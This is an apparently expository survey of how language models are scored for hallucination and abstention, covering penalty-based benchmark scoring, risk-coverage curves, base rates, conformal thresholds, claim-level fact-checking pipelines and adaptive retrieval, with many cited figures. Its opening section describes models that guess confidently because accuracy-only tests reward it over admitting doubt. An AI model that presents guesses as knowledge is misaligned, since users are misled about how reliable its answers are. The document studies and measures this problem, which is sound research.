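Most tests of language models set the penalty c to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models keep guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess earns p points on average, which is more than a model gets for admitting doubt. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers use such scores to select and tune models, so a model that guesses has an advantage over an equally knowledgeable one that admits doubt.

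The successor paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but deducting more than about 0.08 points per error puts GPT-5-mini ahead. GPT-5-mini also mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When instructed never to abstain, it got 5.8 percentage points more questions right and 55.9 points more wrong.

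Kalai and colleagues propose that every test state a confidence threshold t in its instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the cost formula solved for c, so a threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of 3. The 2026 paper tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The safeguard lowered all four models' scores under ordinary accuracy scoring (GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42) but raised them under a stated penalty of 1 (GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30). A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard even though it reduces errors.

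Stating the penalty in the question also helped by itself. Without the safeguard, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when graders applied a penalty of 1 without telling it, and 0.18 when the question stated the scoring rule. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but without the safeguard they still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

In smaller models, a confidence threshold stated in the prompt may have little or no effect. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The threshold had little effect even when the prompt also stated the probability that the model's answer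 was correct.

Training on stated thresholds helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain according to the threshold in the prompt. The version trained on four different thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made it answer 93% of questions at a threshold where it had answered very few.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, had more success with a prompt that asks for a confidence score, states the reward for each outcome and lists principles such as truthfulness. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4, so answering was worthwhile only above a confidence of 0.7. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 64.5% of those right, so it must have answered many on which its chance of being right was below 0.7. Ranking the answers by stated confidence and keeping the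 same number from the top gave 67.7% accuracy. On the other two models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B, the full prompt did better than the ranking.

These results weaken the hope that a model will apply a threshold once it is told one, although simple arithmetic still shows that accuracy scoring rewards guessing. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's calibrated confidence predicted when it would abstain about ten times as strongly as other factors, such as the difficulty of the question, which suggests that it has a usable estimate of its own reliability. Yet Moon cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the instructed threshold was only 10%. It is therefore safer to get a score from the model and have ordinary software compare it with the threshold. Users rarely state a threshold, as the 2026 paper acknowledges,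 so someone else has to choose one.

### Risk and coverage

Raising the threshold makes the remaining answers more reliable but leaves fewer of them. A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off by plotting the error rate among the answers kept (risk) against the share of answers kept (coverage). To draw one, an evaluator sorts a labelled set of answers by confidence, keeps the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on, and records the error rate at each step.

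Moon's experiment gives four points on such a curve, each averaged over the 12 small models on 500 questions. Software outside the model showed an answer only if the answer's recalibrated score exceeded the threshold.

| Threshold | Coverage | Errors among answers shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | about 53% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 11% |

A score with no ranking ability would give a flat line at a 53% error rate. A perfect score would have no errors until coverage reached 47%, the share of questions that the models could answer correctly. The real score had a 29% error rate at 46% coverage. With the prompt that offered "I abstain", the models answered 7% to 9% of questions whatever the threshold, so the results covered only that part of the curve.

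The curve depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so temperature scaling doesn't change it. It also offers a way to choose a threshold without calibrated probabilities. At each point, the average score per question is

$$coverage \times (1 - risk - c \times risk)$$

and the best threshold is the one where this is highest. With c = 1, the point at 46% coverage earns about 0.19 per question and the point at 17% earns about 0.11. With c = 3, the point at 46% loses 0.07 and the point at 17% earns about 0.05.

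A low error rate among the answers shown can be misleading, because a model can achieve it by refusing almost everything. Zong and colleagues therefore require a best guess after every abstention, to see what the model would have answered. When they told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if uncertain, errors among its answers fell from 53% to 22%. It abstained on 88% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also on 53% of those it would have got right. Withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence, with the threshold set so that 56% of questions were still answered, removed 66% of the errors and only 18% of the correct answers. With the same "I don't know" instruction, Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of questions.

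The model's tone is a poor substitute for a score. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of answers with a hedge were wrong, compared with 40.2% of those without one. Withholding every hedged answer would have lowered the error rate only from about 44% to 40%, because three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

Instead of withholding a whole answer, a system can show it and highlight the claims that fall below the threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes this because cutting those claims out often leaves an incoherent text.

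### Why the base rate matters

Whether a flag is usually right depends on how common errors are. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the decision model pplx missed 31.5% of hallucinated responses and raised false alarms on 3.2% of clean ones. About 35% of the responses in that test were hallucinated. The table applies the same miss and false-alarm rates to 10,000 responses, varying the share that are hallucinated.

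| Bad responses | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | 2,398 | 208 | 92% |
| 5% | 343 | 304 | 53% |
| 1% | 69 | 317 | 18% |

In general, with base rate b, miss rate m and false alarm rate f,

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

When only 1% of responses are bad, clean responses outnumber bad ones 99 to 1, so even a small false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. A reviewer would have to open between five and six flagged responses, on average, to find one real error.

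The base rate also affects which detector is the better choice. On the same test, gpt-6-sol had a miss rate of 5.9% and a false alarm rate of 28.8%. At a base rate of 35%, it is a better choice than pplx if a miss is more than about twice as harmful as a false alarm. At 1%, a miss would have to be about 99 times as harmful, and only about 3% of gpt-6-sol's flags would be right.

Even 18% may be too optimistic for pplx. The calculation assumes that the miss rate stays the same as errors become rarer, but the errors that better assistants make may well be harder to catch.

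A stricter threshold makes flags more trustworthy but misses more hallucinations. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a version of Llama-3-8B trained to detect hallucinations in retrieval-augmented answers. At its default threshold, the detector caught 82.9% of hallucinations and raised false alarms on 17.3% of faithful answers. It caught 60.5% when false alarms were limited to 5%, and 35.4% when they were limited to 1%. If 1% of answers contain hallucinations, moving from the default threshold to the 1% limit raises the share of flags that are correct from about 5% to 26%, but the detector then misses almost two thirds of the hallucinations. The 35.4% is an average, and results differed widely across the six datasets. With the 1% limit, the detector caught 57.4% of hallucinations in answers about Covid-19 and 3.0% in the DROP dataset.

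Calibrated scores need correcting too when the base rate changes. Suppose a score p is calibrated on data where a share b of answers is wrong, and the new share is b′. If wrong answers still look like the old wrong answers and right ones like the old right ones, Bayes' rule gives the corrected score p′:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-b'}{b'}$$

When the share of wrong answers falls from 35% to 1%, the odds that an answer is correct rise by a factor of about 53. An answer with a confidence of 0.2 should then have a confidence of 0.93, so a system that kept the old scores would withhold many correct answers. The opposite change is more dangerous. If developers calibrate a detector where 1% of answers are wrong and use it where 35% are, an answer with a score of 0.95 has only a 0.26 probability of being correct.

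The new base rate can come from labelling a random sample. A cheaper estimate uses q, the share of responses that the detector flags, as long as the miss and false alarm rates still hold:

$$b' = \frac{q - f}{1 - m - f}$$

If pplx flagged 5% of responses, for example, about 2.8% of them would be bad. If it flagged about 3.2%, the flags could all be false alarms.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods set a threshold from labelled examples and guarantee an error rate, even if the scores aren't probabilities. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, uses one to guarantee that a detector catches a chosen share of hallucinations. The detector's score rises with the likelihood of a hallucination, so it runs in the opposite direction to a confidence score. For a catch rate of 95%, the steps are:

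1. Collect labelled hallucinations, say 599 of them, and score each one.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply the permitted miss rate, 5%, by 599 + 1. The result is 30, so the 30th lowest score becomes the threshold.
4. Flag every new response that scores at or above the threshold.

If a new hallucination comes from the same source as the 599, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 600 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses it only if it lands in the lowest 30, which has a probability of 5%. The argument doesn't depend on the detector being any good. (When the product in step 3 is not a whole number, rounding down preserves the guarantee. Sinha rounds up, which can exceed the permitted miss rate by at most 0.2 percentage points with about 600 examples.)

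The guarantee holds on average over all possible calibration sets and new cases. With one set of 599 examples, the true catch rate will usually be within about two percentage points of 95%, and it could be much lower for one topic if it is higher for others. The same problem arises with fire alarms, and *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a stricter method that, with high probability, keeps the error rate of the threshold in use below the chosen level. Other conformal methods limit an average loss or remove individual claims from a text.

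All of this assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption. A new language model, a new topic or a user trying to get past the detector can break it.

The assumption can also fail within a single system. *GridAnchor* (2026) checks claims that AI agents exchange while operating an energy system. It applies the conformal recipe to clean claims instead of hallucinated ones, in order to limit false alarms to 5%. The false alarm rate was 5.07% at ordinary times, but 16.74% for clean claims made in the same time step as a hallucinated one. The guarantee didn't cover these claims because they did not resemble the calibration examples, so false alarms rose when operators most needed to know which claim was false.

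Moon found a similar problem with recalibrated scores, which also rely on new questions resembling the old ones. One calibrator was fitted on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied to PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the software answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored worse than if it had answered none. With a calibrator fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the threshold was merely cautious.

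### A guaranteed catch rate with useless flags

A conformal guarantee on misses does not limit false alarms. Software that ignored the text and flagged 95% of responses at random would also catch 95% of hallucinations. Sinha's experiments show that real detectors can perform almost as badly as random flagging, or worse.

The detector averaged three scores: how far the response is from the most similar document, how weakly the documents entail the response's least supported sentence, and how many of the response's words have no close match in the documents. The target catch rate was 95% on every dataset.

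| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | Caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The catch rate was close to the target every time, but the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 100%. On Natural Questions, hallucinated responses had an average score of 0.49 and faithful ones 0.11, and the two sets of scores did not overlap. The hallucinated responses were answers to different questions, which rarely resemble the document. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 for hallucinated responses and 0.30 for faithful ones. To catch 95% of the hallucinations, the threshold had to drop to 0.06, which also flagged every faithful response.

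Accepting more missed hallucinations barely reduced false alarms. When the target was to catch 80% of hallucinations in HaluEval, the detector caught 80.6% but also flagged 90.2% of faithful responses. Flagging 80% of all responses at random would have caught about as many hallucinations while flagging only about 80% of faithful responses.

The false alarm rates for RAGTruth and WikiBio are much less precise than the one for HaluEval because they come from few faithful texts. The test included only 65 faithful RAGTruth responses, so the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 77% to 95%. About 92% of the 238 WikiBio texts contained hallucinations, so the 50% rate is based on fewer than 20 faithful texts.

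Sinha concludes that methods based on semantic similarity cannot detect plausible hallucinations, but that a model able to reason about the text can. As a judge on HaluEval, GPT-4o-mini raised false alarms on only 7% of faithful responses but caught just 67% of the hallucinations. It had no conformal threshold, so the experiment doesn't show what its false alarm rate would be at a 95% catch rate. Sinha estimates that similarity scores would have a 78% false alarm rate even at a 67% catch rate, far higher than the judge's. The conclusion about similarity methods is somewhat too broad, since a stronger combination of entailment models caught 93% of hallucinations with a 57% false alarm rate.

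Liu and colleagues also used RAGTruth to test context inconsistency, but with a much larger selection from it. There gpt-6-sol caught 94.1% of the hallucinated responses, almost the same share as Sinha's detector, but falsely flagged only 28.8% of the clean ones, compared with 87.7% for Sinha's. The flags from Sinha's detector on RAGTruth were therefore useless because the similarity scores ranked the responses badly, which no choice of threshold can repair, and not because of the conformal procedure. A team that wants to use a conformal threshold should label some clean responses as well as hallucinated ones and count how many of the clean ones the threshold flags.

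## How do scores for single claims become a verdict on a whole text?

A threshold applies to one score at a time, but a long answer can contain dozens of claims. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested fact-checking software on 380 model responses averaging 465 words and 31 sentences. To judge a text like that, the software has to choose which claims to check, separate them, find evidence for each and combine the results. A mistake at any of these steps can change the verdict, even if every score is calibrated.

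### Choosing and splitting claims

FActScore (2023) set the pattern for later methods by splitting a biography into atomic facts, each holding one piece of information, and reporting the share that the evidence supports. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) notes that FActScore's splitting method works only for biographies. SAFE (2024), which handles other subjects, rewrites vague references, drops claims that a model rates as irrelevant and checks the rest with Google searches. The paper introducing VeriScore, a rival system from the same year, objects that the relevance check also removes many verifiable claims.

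Opinions, instructions and headings are neither true nor false, so skipping them saves money without hiding errors. In tests by Wang and colleagues, SAFE checked an average of 94 claims per response, VeriScore checked 34, and ElementCheck, which starts from whole sentences, checked 18. But the software can also skip checkable claims, and a text can pass because its worst sentence was skipped. With GPT-4o-mini as its model, ElementCheck gave no verdict on 6.5% to 27.3% of the checkable sentences, depending on the type of text.

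Splitting can go wrong even when every resulting claim is checked correctly. Take the sentence "Kate Winslet won an Oscar for *Titanic*." It is false, since she won her Oscar eleven years later, for *The Reader*. A splitter that aims for the smallest possible claims might produce these two:

- Kate Winslet was in *Titanic*.
- Kate Winslet won an Oscar.

Both claims are true, so a perfect checker with perfect evidence marks both as supported, and the false sentence passes. The error was in the word "for", which neither claim contains. If the splitter had left the sentence whole, a list of Oscar winners would have refuted it. Splitting can also turn a true sentence into a false claim. For example, "Many journalists predicted that *Titanic* would lose money" is true, but the claim is false if the splitter keeps only "*Titanic* would lose money".

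*CREDENCE* (2026) cites evidence that splitting text into claims improves fact-checking, and also evidence that splitting too finely can harm it. Leaving every sentence whole is also a problem, because a single label would hide differences between the claims in a sentence. For example, one sentence in Wang and colleagues' data says that rinsing the mouth with a glucose solution delays fatigue, and that the cyclist Chris Froome did this in the 2015 Tour de France. The claim about fatigue is labelled as supported and the one about Froome as lacking evidence.

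ElementCheck tries to combine the benefits of both. It lists the pairs of entities that a sentence links, such as Winslet and the Oscar, and treats them as a graph. If the graph is connected and no two entities are more than three links apart, a model judges the whole sentence. Otherwise, the model judges each pair separately, with the full sentence as context. The sentence counts as refuted if any pair is refuted, and as supported only if every pair is supported. If pairs remain unresolved, the software writes a new claim about them and searches again.

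### Finding the evidence

A second search improves the detection of unsupported sentences more than a larger first search does. In a version of ElementCheck that didn't use the graph to sort sentences, GPT-4o-mini caught 16% of the unsupported sentences with ten search results and 11% with twenty. With ten results and a new search for the unresolved parts, it caught 52%, but the share of supported sentences it recognised fell from 95% to 89%.

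On 2,468 sentences that all three systems judged, ElementCheck had a balanced accuracy of 57% across the three labels, compared with 52% for VeriScore and 48% for FastFact, a cheaper system from 2025. When "refuted" and "not enough evidence" counted as one label, ElementCheck and VeriScore both scored about 74%. Every version had difficulty with contradictions. Even with the stronger GPT-5.1, ElementCheck labeled only 25% of the refuted sentences correctly.

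Reports by AI research agents are harder to check, because the evidence for one sentence can be spread over a whole scientific paper. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro et al., 2026) tested fact-checkers on 621 claims from 15 such reports. The paper's own system, DeepFact-Eval, reads the full report for context, runs several searches, summarises the documents it finds and asks detailed follow-up questions about each one. All the systems in the table used GPT-4.1.

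| System | Accuracy | Supported claims recognised | Cost per claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 61% of the claims were supported, so a program that called every claim supported would have beaten the three cheapest systems. Those systems judge short search snippets and tend to answer "unsupported" when the snippets are inconclusive. GPT-Researcher, by contrast, accepted nearly all the supported claims but also almost four fifths of the unsupported ones. With GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2%. Checking claims in groups saves money because related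 claims need the same documents, and *EAVer* (2026) trains a single agent to group claims and store evidence for reuse.

### Supported, refuted or not enough evidence

Models easily mistake missing evidence for a refutation, so *LLMpedia* (2026) instructs its judge to label a claim "refuted" only when the evidence states something incompatible with it. Without that rule, gaps in the evidence would inflate the count of false claims.

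Fact-checkers sometimes choose the third label, "not enough evidence", when they shouldn't, and sometimes fail to choose it when they should. They can wrongly choose it even when the evidence is complete. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had a small open model judge 293 claims, using collections so small that almost any search would find the right passages. The search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The model still labelled 34 claims "not enough information" when the evidence should have settled them, and it had been given complete evidence for 33 of those.

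In 15 of those 33 cases, the model chose the label. In the other 18, it chose "supported" or "refuted" and the software overruled it. One of the software's rules requires at least one passage that the model has rated, with a confidence of 0.6 or more, as backing the verdict. Such rules are meant to stop unfounded verdicts, but on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, they lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%. Answering "refuted" every time would have scored 66%. In some of the overruled cases, the model had entered the wrong verdict by mistake. For a claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions, it reasoned correctly that the evidence refuted the claim, but then entered "supported". The software found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

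When the same model had to search full collections, including the whole of Wikipedia, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and more elaborate search procedures didn't recover the loss. These results come from one small model and from claims the researchers had also used to develop the system. Repeating a run with identical evidence changed 20 of the 293 verdicts, so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

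The more dangerous error is to accept incomplete evidence as support. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained a small verifier on examples where a placeholder stood in for the missing evidence. It recognised every placeholder in the test, but none of 54 cases where the passage was on topic but didn't settle the claim. It usually labelled these claims as supported. Its average probability for "not enough information" was 0.013, so a confidence threshold would have caught few of the errors. Training on nearly sufficient passages raised recognition to 69%.

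Large language models can also go wrong by filling gaps in the evidence from memory. A passage saying that *Titanic* won eleven Oscars doesn't show that Cameron won one for directing, but a model that has learned this fact may mark the claim as supported. *InteGround* (2025) found this pattern in language models and recommends combining them with entailment models, which are stricter but miss more real support. Larger models may not do better. In *Veri-R1* (2025), models with 7 or 8 billion parameters recognised fewer cases of missing evidence than their 3-billion versions. Accuracy rose with confidence for "supported" and "refuted", but not consistently for "not enough information".

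Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest for fact-checking software scored above 0.1 on claims with missing or conflicting evidence. The search for evidence may be part of the problem, since the contest credits a verdict only if the system's evidence also matches the reference evidence well enough (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025).

Whether fact-checking models are overconfident on claims with a definite answer seems to depend on how hard the claims are. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.235 for the confidence Gemini 2.5 Pro stated about scientific claims. Combining the model's token probabilities with the consistency of its reasoning cut this to 0.129. But Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, found an ECE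 of about 0.01 for GPT-5.4 with web search, which judged 93 of 95 claims correctly.

Yang also tested a version that could answer "uncertain". It withheld six verdicts and still made two errors, as many as the version that answered everything. However, the test was easy, since GPT-5.4 got 92 of the claims right without searching. Every claim was also known to be true or false, so the test doesn't show how the model would behave when the evidence is missing.

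### Twenty claims at 0.95

Suppose a text contains 20 claims, each with a calibrated confidence score of 0.95. The expected number of errors is 20 × 0.05 = 1, whether or not the errors are related, because expected values add up.

The chance that all 20 claims are right does depend on how the errors are related. If they are independent, it is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Now suppose that errors always occur together. For example, 5% of biographies might describe the wrong person and get every claim wrong, while the rest contain no errors. Each claim is still right 95% of the time, but the chance that a text has no errors is 0.95. If instead every text contains exactly one false claim, equally likely to be any of the 20, each claim is again right 95% of the time and the chance of a text without errors is 0. In general, for claims with scores p₁, p₂ and so on,

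$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\sum_i (1-p_i)\right) \le P(\text{all right}) \le \min_i p_i$$

Errors in real texts probably cluster somewhat, because claims share sources and build on one another. Suppose that 3% of biographies confuse two people and get everything wrong, and that all other errors are independent. If 95% of claims are right overall, the chance that a biography with 20 claims has no errors is about 0.64.

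When scores are very high, it hardly matters whether errors are independent. For a 95% chance that all 20 claims in a text are right, each claim needs a score of 0.9974 if errors are independent, and 0.9975 is enough however they are related. Few detectors are calibrated that finely. Even moderate overconfidence has a large effect over 20 claims. If claims scored 0.95 are really right 90% of the time, the expected number of errors doubles from one to two, and the chance of a text without errors, assuming independence, drops from 0.36 to 0.12.

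### Average, minimum or product

The three texts in this table all have an average score of 0.95. The product of a text's claim scores is the chance that every claim in it is right, if errors are independent.

| Scores in the text | Average | Minimum | Product | Expected errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 claims at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 19 claims at 0.99, one at 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 1 |
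| 5 claims at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The usual method is to average the claim scores. For instance, one of the pipelines in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) scores each claim from 0 to 1 and reports the mean. The average is useful for comparing two models over many texts, and multiplying the average chance of error by the number of claims gives the number of corrections an editor should expect. It is a bad basis for deciding whether to publish a particular text, because it ignores length and a writer can raise it by adding obviously true claims.

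The minimum score is useful for deciding what a person should read first. In the text with one score of 0.19, correcting that claim raises the chance that everything is right from 0.16 to 0.83. In the text with 20 equal scores, correcting any one claim raises it only from 0.36 to 0.38, so an editor has to read the whole text or none of it.

The product of the claim scores is suited to deciding whether to publish a text without review when a single error would be unacceptable, as in instructions for taking a medicine. The scores must be calibrated. If errors cluster, the product is too low and the software sends more texts to review than necessary, which is safer than sending too few.

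Some systems combine labels instead of scores and use the worst label as the verdict, as ElementCheck does within a sentence. This rule makes false alarms more likely as texts get longer. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and these errors are independent, it would reject 64% of error-free texts with 20 claims.

Asking the model for one score on the whole response avoids having to combine the scores for single claims, but the result is less useful. *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (2024) found that these overall scores were generally higher than the average score for the response's individual facts, and that the fact with the highest confidence strongly influenced them. A reader worried about the weakest claim would want the fact with the lowest confidence to have that influence.

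### Removing doubtful claims

Software can delete a text's doubtful claims and publish the rest, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole text. Mohri and Hashimoto developed a conformal version of this, in which the probability that the remaining claims are all correct is at least a chosen level, such as 95%. As in other conformal methods, the threshold comes from labelled texts, but here it is based on the highest score of any false claim in each text. With 99 labelled texts, the software sorts these 99 scores and uses the 95th lowest as the threshold. It then removes every claim in a new text that scores at or below the threshold. If the new text comes from the same source as the labelled ones, there is at least a 95% chance that this removes all its false claims.

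An empty text also meets the guarantee, because it contains no false claims. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) therefore measures the quality of such methods by how many claims they keep. Rehman and Yeh counted the remaining claims in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) for two models that answered questions using retrieved documents. The table shows the results at the 95% target.

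| Model | Questions | Claims kept | Answers with any claims left | Share of those with every claim supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 24% | 36% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 11% | 17% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 43% | 51% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 27% | 39% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 12% | 21% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 39% | 60% | 95% |

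On Natural Questions, about 98% of GPT-6 Luna's filtered answers contained no unsupported claims, but that figure includes empty answers, which made up 83% of the total. Only about 15% of the questions received an answer that had content and was fully supported, compared with 65% without the filter. Each model's own labels determined which claims counted as supported, so the true error rates could be different.

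The losses were large partly because the scores measured similarity, which is a weak indicator of support. The small sample also increased the losses. With 30 labelled answers and a 95% target, the threshold is the highest score that any false claim received in all 30, so one false claim with a high score can cause most of the text to be removed. Better scores, more labelled answers and a model that makes fewer errors would each allow more of the text to be kept.

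Deletion can also break an argument by removing a step and leaving the conclusion. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a later method that accounts for the logical links between claims, but those links must be known in advance. Another way to keep more text is to accept a weaker guarantee. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters descriptions of images, limits the average share of false claims among those kept. At a limit of 5%, texts with 20 remaining claims could each contain one false claim on average, which may be fine for a draft that an editor will read but not for a medical leaflet.

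### How fact-checkers use these tools

Mike Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, writes enthusiastically in *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026) about leaving an AI agent to check 82 photos from X overnight in November 2026. One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found an interview suggesting that the two first met around 2009. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, but the Xbox edition only came out in June 2005.

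Many of the other checks traced a photo to an older fact-check, which Caulfield considers normal and valuable work. The agent couldn't read SynthID, a watermark in some AI-generated images, so he added that test by hand in a couple of cases. He writes that the results need human validation but save hours, and he expects every fact-checker to be supervising batches of AI checks by mid-2027.

Caulfield judged the work of an agent he had built himself, which weakens his account, and he doesn't say how many of the 82 checks contained errors. His published examples link to sources but have no confidence scores, so a reviewer couldn't use scores to decide which to read first. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a more cautious approach. The British fact-checking charity is building a public, auditable benchmark to independently evaluate the output of leading AI models.

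Huang and colleagues tested how well doctoral-level specialists, rather than professional fact-checkers, review AI verdicts. Working alone, the specialists were right on 60.8% of hidden test claims from their own fields. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable agents, they were right on 90.9%. Some of that gain may come from seeing the same claims again. Wrong verdicts from an agent misled the specialists on only 2.8% of the claims. On 11.2% of the claims, both the specialist and the agent started out wrong, and review corrected none of those errors.

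## Does low confidence tell an assistant when to search?

Fact-checking software usually looks for evidence on every claim it checks. An assistant that answers questions can either rely on what the model learned in training or fetch documents first. Fetching documents takes time and money, and sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. Searching only when the model is unsure, which researchers call adaptive retrieval, seems an obvious compromise.

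### How assistants decide when to search

Some early systems searched after every reasoning step. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, describes a move from such fixed schedules to searching when the model seems to lack knowledge. In FLARE, the method of *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023), the model drafts its next sentence. If the draft contains a low-probability token, the software uses the sentence as a search query, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. DRAGIN (2024) also measures how much the rest of the text depends on the uncertain token.

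Self-RAG (2023) trains the model to write one special token when it needs documents and other tokens to grade the retrieved passages. Adaptive-RAG (2024) instead uses a classifier to predict how complex the question is and choose between no search, one search and a series of searches. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, object that such a classifier may not suit a different model, since its labels might not match what that model can answer.

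Asking a model directly whether it needs to search can fail badly. When Chen and colleagues let Qwen2.5-7B decide, it requested a search on 0.1% of questions, although searching every time raised its accuracy from 22.8% to 35.8%. The 72-billion-parameter version requested one on 51%.

Some newer agents use reinforcement learning to learn both when to search and how to answer. According to *SAAS* (2026), agents rewarded only for the final answer learn to search by default, because the reward doesn't depend on whether a search was necessary. Guo and colleagues instead train the model to signal when it is uncertain, and ordinary software decides whether to search. One version states its confidence after its answer and is trained with the scoring rule described in the second section. Another writes a marker in the middle of its reasoning when a step seems unreliable. In training, a right answer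 scores 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scores −2 without the marker and 0 with it.

### Rescues and harms

Retrieved documents can correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) measured both effects as shares of all questions. The rescue rate is the share that the model gets wrong without documents and right with them, and the harm rate is the share that it gets right without documents and wrong with them. The change in accuracy is the rescue rate minus the harm rate.

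The tests covered two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, in seven settings of about 2,000 short factual questions each. The table compares the models' unaided answers with their answers based on five passages. In three settings, the passages came from a small pool supplied with each question, which usually contained the answer. In the other four, the software searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages.

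| Questions | Model | Passages from | Unaided | Five passages | Rescued | Harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 8B | Pool | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% |
| Natural Questions | 8B | Pool | 23.7% | 65.9% | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| MS MARCO | 8B | Pool | 14.7% | 30.8% | 18.9% | 2.8% |
| TriviaQA | 8B | Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| Natural Questions | 8B | Wikipedia | 23.7% | 32.3% | 16.9% | 8.4% |
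| TriviaQA | 32B | Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% |
| Natural Questions | 32B | Wikipedia | 34.8% | 34.6% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

Giving the larger model five Wikipedia passages lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 68.2% to 61.6%. The passages corrected some wrong answers but made more right answers wrong. On the same questions, the smaller model gained 30 points from pool passages and only 1.4 points from Wikipedia, so the quality of the search matters as much as the model's knowledge.

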